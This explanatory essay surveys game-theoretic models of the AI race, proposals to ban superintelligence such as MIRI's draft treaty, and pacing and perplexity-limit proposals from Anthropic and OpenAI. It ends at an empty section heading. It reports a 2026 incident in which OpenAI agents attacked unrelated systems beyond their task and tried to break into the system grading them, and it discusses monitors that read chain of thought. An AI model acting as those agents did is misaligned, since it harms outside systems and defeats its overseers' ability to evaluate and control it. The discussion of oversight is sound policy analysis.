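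Larger improvements require a much more equal split. Reaching e = 0.2 takes a split of about 61 to 39, and e = 0.1 about 55 to 45. Giving a rival 1% leaves e at 0.9 and the chance of disaster at 89%. So although a tiny share of a huge fortune could end world poverty, it would do little to calm a rival, at least if rivals value money this way. Money may also fail to reassure a state that fears conquest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

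Merging would also reduce the number of competitors, which usually lowers the risk. The table below applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

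Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a new reason to take fewer precautions. But if enmity is low and precautions matter more than skill in deciding who wins, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, though safer still to know no one's. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team taking desperate risks is then unlikely to win.

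### Whether danger can stop a race already under way

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can react if a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

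If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the disaster rate is constant and below this value, racing is more profitable and no lasting restraint is stable. When the rate is above (1 − g)α, the gain a firm gets from its own extra speed, unrestrained racing by both is not stable. Between these two values, the firms could settle into either racing or restraint. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.8, they would drop to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms could sustain restraint at lower levels of danger.

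These firms can cooperate even though they care only about profits. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader prefers to keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the risk would continue in the meantime.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. At intermediate levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if firms reveal their internal progress soon enough, because a long delay lets a cheater build a large lead before its rival reacts. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they studied firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When those firms cannot observe each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

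This is consistent with the earlier finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two models concern different uses of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have no agreement to enforce, so learning how close the race is can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use the same information to respond when a rival stops cooperating. Publishing capabilities may therefore be unhelpful unless there is an agreement, in which case it may be essential.

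Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that once a race has begun, the risk of a shared catastrophe deters no one, however severe the catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to deploy its system anyway, a state faces the danger whether or not it deploys too, so only the prize affects its choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting conditions, in which rational players deploy systems whose expected value is negative. The region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because deployment becomes less worthwhile but the players' behavior stays the same.

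The cancellation also appears in the first table of this section. If the rival races and the risk is 20%, the danger lowers a state's payoff by 18 points whether it races or pauses, and racing is better by 8 points. If the rival pauses, however, racing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Tan's result therefore applies strongly to a state that is sure its rival will race, but only weakly to one whose restraint could persuade the rival to stop.

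Tan suggests two remedies. A developer could be liable for twice the loss that each side would suffer, because a catastrophe would harm both, or the winner could share the prize. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan replies that the same failures could also cause smaller disasters, and that a developer cannot know beforehand which kind of disaster it risks, so the threat of liability might still deter it.

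*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a catastrophe would be bad enough, it can be rational for a state to hold back even when its rival races. The paper assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. By its formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, would race if a catastrophe were less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they would face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the winner's advantage were 30% smaller, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

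The outcome can differ when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both were equally careful, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because the leader's caution gives the laggard a better chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues call their pause a moratorium, but in their equations a state that pauses can still win the race, and its system is then perfectly safe. Pausing in this sense is closer to building superintelligence with full precautions than to not building it, so their results support a careful pace better than they support a ban.

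### The argument that nobody wins

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing also count against it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat a nuclear power could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and control is likely to be hardest when growth is very rapid.

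Two more dangers follow from the same assumption. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centers before the project was finished. It would refrain only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. If the project did keep control of the system, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

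The argument is persuasive against anyone who holds that assumption, but weaker against someone who wants a moderate lead for ordinary economic or military reasons, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rivals could use cyberattacks to keep a leader from pulling far ahead, and that in some catastrophes no human group would hold the advantage. By September 2026, the Bangor Daily News, a local American newspaper, had published a version of the argument in *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026).

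A state may race even if it accepts that nobody would win. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States believes that either outcome would end its existence, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it came to see the chance of a Chinese project as below 10%. Intelligence, inspections or a treaty could bring about that change, but an appeal to humanity's common interest would not be enough.

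### What the models leave out

**Each state contains many players.** Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but the United States has several frontier developers that compete with one another as well as with China. The five-team column above is therefore more relevant than the two-team one. Politicians and executives also have their own goals. Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election every four years may favor a short-term gain over a long-term national interest. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that fast development could decide whether an aging leader dies or lives more or less forever.

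**Rivals may disagree about the danger.** If one state in the first table believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 20%, the optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would have kept an agreement, but it now races too, because racing gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. Perfect verification would not help, because the optimist does not want to comply. In most of the models above, this problem does not arise because both sides have the same beliefs.

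Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing the international summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. Later American policy suggests the opposite. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). A shared estimate of the danger would not guarantee caution either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

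**People may not play as theory predicts.** *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares human players with language models in a simulated race. Unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance of a setback for the eventual winner. The language models chose more extreme strategies than the humans, who varied more. Because the setback hits only the winner, the experiment cannot show how people would act if a catastrophe could harm everyone.

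**There may be no finish line.** Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that AI leads are temporary because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Seeing that the approach worked was enough to redirect its competitors. In their view, racing can even help rivals advance, and talk of a race makes each country's defensive investment look like aggression to the other. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise compares AI competition to a series of different events.

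If Arbel and Tokson are right, winning is worth less than the models assume, and cooperation should be easier than they suggest. But even if a careful developer wins, leaks could let a careless rival build its own system a few months later. Most of the models leave out this risk because they end when the first system arrives.

The main challenge to the claim that leads are temporary is that rapid recursive self-improvement by AI could make a lead of a few months permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. METR measured a moderate acceleration at Anthropic, but this does not settle the question. A government that fears a permanent loss may race before anyone knows the answer.

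## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

People who want a ban on superintelligence usually begin by arguing that nobody knows how to control it. If no one can control such a system, it hardly matters how careful the company building it is or which country it is built in, because the danger comes from the system itself. Whoever built it would impose that danger on eight billion other people. On this view, the only sound rule is that nobody builds superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it.

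The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has developed this argument in the most detail. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can edit a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers already struggle with easier versions of the problem, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden material and keeping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Harder problems will probably appear only when a system is so capable that its developers get no second attempt at solving them. A government that waits for clear signs of danger may therefore act too late.

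MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, but a ban can be justified with much less certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough, because societies impose strict safeguards on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are guesses about something without precedent, so they aren't reliable forecasts. But anyone who wants to go ahead needs to be confident that the risk is low, and the evidence for that is no better.

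Supporters of a ban want a treaty because other developers could catch up if only one or two countries paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused. If the United States and China both paused but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

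In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

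The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Retired Admiral Mike Mullen, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope also signed. Some of the people best placed to comply with a prohibition did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among the missing names, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause.

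Agreement came more easily because the sentence doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how to measure buy-in, or what would happen to a country that went ahead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by another signatory, relays the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that any concrete version would be far harder to sign. Ball is probably right, and MIRI's draft treaty suggests why.

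### A draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, many of them modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In a later conference version, Scher and colleagues present it as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would monitor compliance and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join and would have a strong reason to, because only members could keep large clusters of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it already does with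 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The central rule limits the compute used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

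Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would allow under supervision. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft would ban.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10^21) |
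| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (7.2 × 10^23) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (6.3 × 10^24) |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban | A large upgrade to an existing model |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which EU law begins to presume systemic risk. It would have blocked the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. People could go on using them, partly because many of their weights are public. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model,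 and because better training methods could reduce that amount.

To stop anyone training in secret, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a facility open to inspectors. A cluster just below that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24.

Limits on compute alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research. The technical body could ban or monitor work on more efficient training for general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better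 AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Democracies may find the ban on research the hardest part to accept, because members would have to stop people from publishing or teaching the banned work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. Whether that law is compatible with free speech remains unsettled.

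A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then send inspectors, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. The same measures could apply to countries that never joined. A member taking Protective Actions would have to publish its reasons, minimize harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

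This system would be much stronger against small countries than against the two that matter most, the United States and China. Because inspections need the Council's unanimous approval, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, and if they found a secret project, it would have to tolerate the project or attack a nuclear power. The draft permits the attack without prior approval, but a promise not to retaliate would be unreliable by then. The agreement between the two countries would probably depend more on shared fear of the technology than on the threat of punishment.

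Critics also doubt that everyone would share that fear. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a ban would leave development to outlaws, and that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, because they don't want to die either. This argument works for governments that believe superintelligence would kill them, but a government that put the risk at only 5% could still find racing to build it attractive. The treaty's members would then have to stop that government by denying it chips or by using force.

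### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. The world would forgo some useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think unrestrained development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

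They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, argues in response that support for a policy can appear suddenly, perhaps after a near miss, and proposes gradual steps. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting binding limits. The incident channel the two countries agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but it does not require either to tell the other what it is training.

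The longer governments wait, the more intrusive a treaty may need to be. According to Scher and colleagues, existing models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so a treaty could focus on training new ones. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to police how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. OpenAI's agents already do a good share of its shorter research tasks, so a treaty signed now would probably need controls on use that their draft treaty barely develops.

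Many people worry most that a prohibition would mean losing potential cures. Several signatories of the Statement reply that medicine needs specialized tools, not superintelligence, and the draft lets the technical body authorize medical AI even above the compute limit. This only partly addresses the worry, because a superintelligent researcher might find treatments that narrower tools would miss.

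Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives overall depends partly on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. Suppose also that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people alive, and that waiting would remove the risk completely. Building it now would then mean 800 million expected deaths, about as many as would occur during 13 years of delay. At a 1% risk, the break-even delay falls to 16 months. If the risk is 10% but superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the break-even delay rises to more than 130 years.

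A ban lasting decades is hard to justify to someone who expects enormous medical gains from superintelligence, thinks the risk is small and counts only people now living. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

### Campaigners, lawmakers and voters

Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, is the best-known campaigner for a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed level of compute, with an international agency to enforce the ban. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), written for a wider audience in the magazine Persuasion, argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that uses export controls,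 sanctions and shared intelligence to deter others from building it. Enforcement looks possible today because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, but it may become impossible within a few years as chips and algorithms improve.

Miotti finds encouragement in nuclear nonproliferation because no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so a ban that failed to stop as many countries would fail at its purpose.

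According to Miotti, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned that superintelligence could cause extinction and have called for binding limits, "up to a ban". The wording suggests that some would accept limits short of a ban. The bill from Sanders and Casar would go further. Writing in TIME in September 2026, Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

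American voters are more receptive to prohibition than most politicians are, though their answers depend heavily on the question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in late September. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% of respondents opposed companies building it. 61% thought humans would keep little or no control if companies did build it.

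People give milder answers when asked about AI in general. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% found the pace about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly under half said the same of competition with China.

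But more Americans want to slow AI down than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favored independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. MIRI's draft would immediately halt larger general-purpose models, so it probably has less support than the 58% who oppose superintelligence might suggest.

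Advocates have sometimes read too much into polling. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults that accompanied the Statement, found that 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including people who would accept slower progress under regulation.

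### When the ban would end

Neither the Statement nor the draft treaty has an end date, so critics can fairly ask whether "until it is safe" means forever. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They would also want a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add other conditions, for example on unemployment. The United States and China would make the final decision, and the draft doesn't require the public buy-in that the Statement demands.

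Setting no end date is sensible, because a deadline could arrive before anyone had solved the problem. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer an agreement that could last for decades and that leaders could end early.

But their conditions may be impossible to meet. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, as they argue, a long record of success with weaker systems won't prove that the methods will work on very capable ones. Researchers could study existing models, and the technical body could authorize larger training runs for safety evaluations, but at some point somebody would have to take a step that no experiment had fully tested.

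OpenAI proposes using AI to speed up alignment research, arguing that people cannot make enough progress without it. Scher and colleagues reply that AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while AI strong enough to solve it may already be out of control. If they are right, human researchers would need a long ban to give them time to do the work, but if OpenAI is right, a long ban would mostly delay the discoveries that could allow it to be lifted.

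### What exactly would be illegal

The organizers of the Statement define superintelligence in two ways. Its introduction describes systems that beat all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most". A system that was brilliant at most tasks but poor at a few would be superintelligent only under the press release's definition. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition captures the fear behind the ban, but inspectors could not safely test whether a system meets it.

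*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), separates what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the prohibition should mainly cover a runaway process toward superintelligence, and that it needs precise definitions that officials can enforce across borders. Powerful general AI that already exists involves too many gray areas for a simple ban, so it needs capable regulators. The prohibition can define its limit by compute, because large amounts of compute are scarce and countable, much like enriched uranium. Chips could carry hardware locks that permit only a set amount of training before the owner needs a new license.

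MIRI's draft uses compute in the same way, treating any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This largely answers the objection that a prohibition would be vague, but it creates a political problem, because a clear limit has to cover many models that nobody considers superintelligent. Politicians would have to explain to voters why building another model like gpt-oss-120B had become illegal while anyone could still download the original.

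## The case for shared limits and a slower pace

Some opponents of a ban accept much of the argument for it, including that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system. But they expect researchers to learn how mostly by studying more capable models, so they think a long halt would also stop much of the research that could end the halt. They prefer *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Every frontier developer would work under the same limits and have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both favor versions of this. Their support makes pacing more likely to happen, but it also invites suspicion, because both companies could keep building and selling AI under their own proposals.

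### The 2023 proposal

OpenAI proposed an early plan of this kind in May 2023. It wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do so. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would back such an agreement, and could keep watch partly by tracking compute and energy use.

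The plan was deliberately narrow. Companies and open-source projects could keep building models below a "significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. The agency would focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and let each country decide what an AI may say. OpenAI saw no reason to slow down immediately, since it considered the risks of 2023's models comparable to those of other internet technologies.

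A yearly cap on AI capability is only as good as the measure of capability it uses, and OpenAI took three and a half years to propose such a measure.

### What changed in 2026

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was one of two developments in the summer of 2026 that led AI companies to seriously consider slowing down. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. That is a personal forecast and may well be too pessimistic about the internet's defenses.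 But he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the problem does not seem limited to one company.

The other development was a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included 1,134 employees of AI companies, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The letter asked for the means to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, which probably helped it attract so many people whose jobs depend on AI progress.

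In September Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He cited the incident and said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The public evidence for this is mixed. METR measured a moderate acceleration at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration.

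In 2023, Amodei saw little point in calls for a pause because he didn't know what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

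Here he disagrees with MIRI and other supporters of a ban. A year of studying today's agents is very valuable if their failures resemble those of a superintelligence. But MIRI's researchers expect the worst problems to appear only in far more capable systems. If they are right, the year would be much less useful and would leave developers overconfident.

### From three steps to a draft law

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps, which need not happen in order:

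- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Banking offers a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products.
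- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The other two steps depend most on the evaluators, because a company's promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can check whether it has.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and the frontier as a whole would advance at a governed pace. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still rejects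 a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits, can be built safely, and must not be built first by authoritarian states. For that last reason, he would also keep export controls on chips while talking to China. The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in October was weaker. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's report that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

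The wait is the most concrete part of the outline, and some simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did, and that researchers go on working with the old model during a wait of w days. As long as the next project would outlast the wait, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/k).

With a 90-day wait, the next model arrives 15 days later if k is 1.2, 45 days later if k is 2, and 81 days later if k is 10. So the rule would cause little delay while AI gives modest help, and much more if recursive self-improvement took off, which is the situation Amodei fears. But a fixed wait cannot guarantee that the safety work will be finished in time, and a regulator would still have to decide when a model counts as "much stronger".

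### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to Constantin, they set out two principles:

- Limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people should evolve. They can loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
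- Passing each capability threshold should require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards in place.

A yearly cap of the kind OpenAI suggested in 2023 would let development continue indefinitely at a lower speed. The new proposal is potentially much stricter because a threshold can stop development altogether until somebody meets the condition for continuing. In principle, it could amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Altman and Brockman accept this, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

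The proponents of shared limits quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, would keep the limits even for an AI whose goals exactly matched its makers' intentions, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore disagree with anyone who would hand decisions to a machine that faithfully served human ideals. A perfectly aligned system might make better choices than people do, but people who could not follow its reasoning could not check its decisions, or reverse them if they turned out to be wrong.

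The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One common method is to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If so, monitorability is a sensible first limit, because a developer that lost it would have trouble telling whether any of its other safeguards worked.

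### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, to tell how close a model is to a threshold. Perplexity applies to the first stage of training, *pretraining*, in which the model learns by predicting each next token in a vast body of text. In a second stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want.

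The formula, which *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives in a more general form, is

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Take a four-word text in which the model gave the correct words probabilities of 0.8, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplied together, these make 1/16. The fourth root of 1/16 is 1/2, so the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Its *log-perplexity*, also called *loss*, is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A better model that gave the last word a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25 would have a perplexity of about 1.68 and a loss of 0.52.

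A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well. With the first model's help, a computer could store those four words in about 4 bits, and with the second model's help, in about 3. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this as central to modern AI. He argues that most techniques in the field use an intelligence that comes from training one very large predictor, so progress in prediction is the best guide to what is coming.

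On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores and a rough estimate of when risks might emerge. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know which ones. He also expects the main forms of alignment auditing to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross before reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

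If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the window runs from a perplexity of about 2.01 down to 1.97. The expected change in ability is large for such a tiny change in the score, so a limit would need very precise measurement.

Compute would be easier to count, but it is becoming a less useful guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' disclosures, relays a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Better methods explain much of the recent progress. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would automatically account for better pretraining methods.

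### Where a perplexity limit could fail

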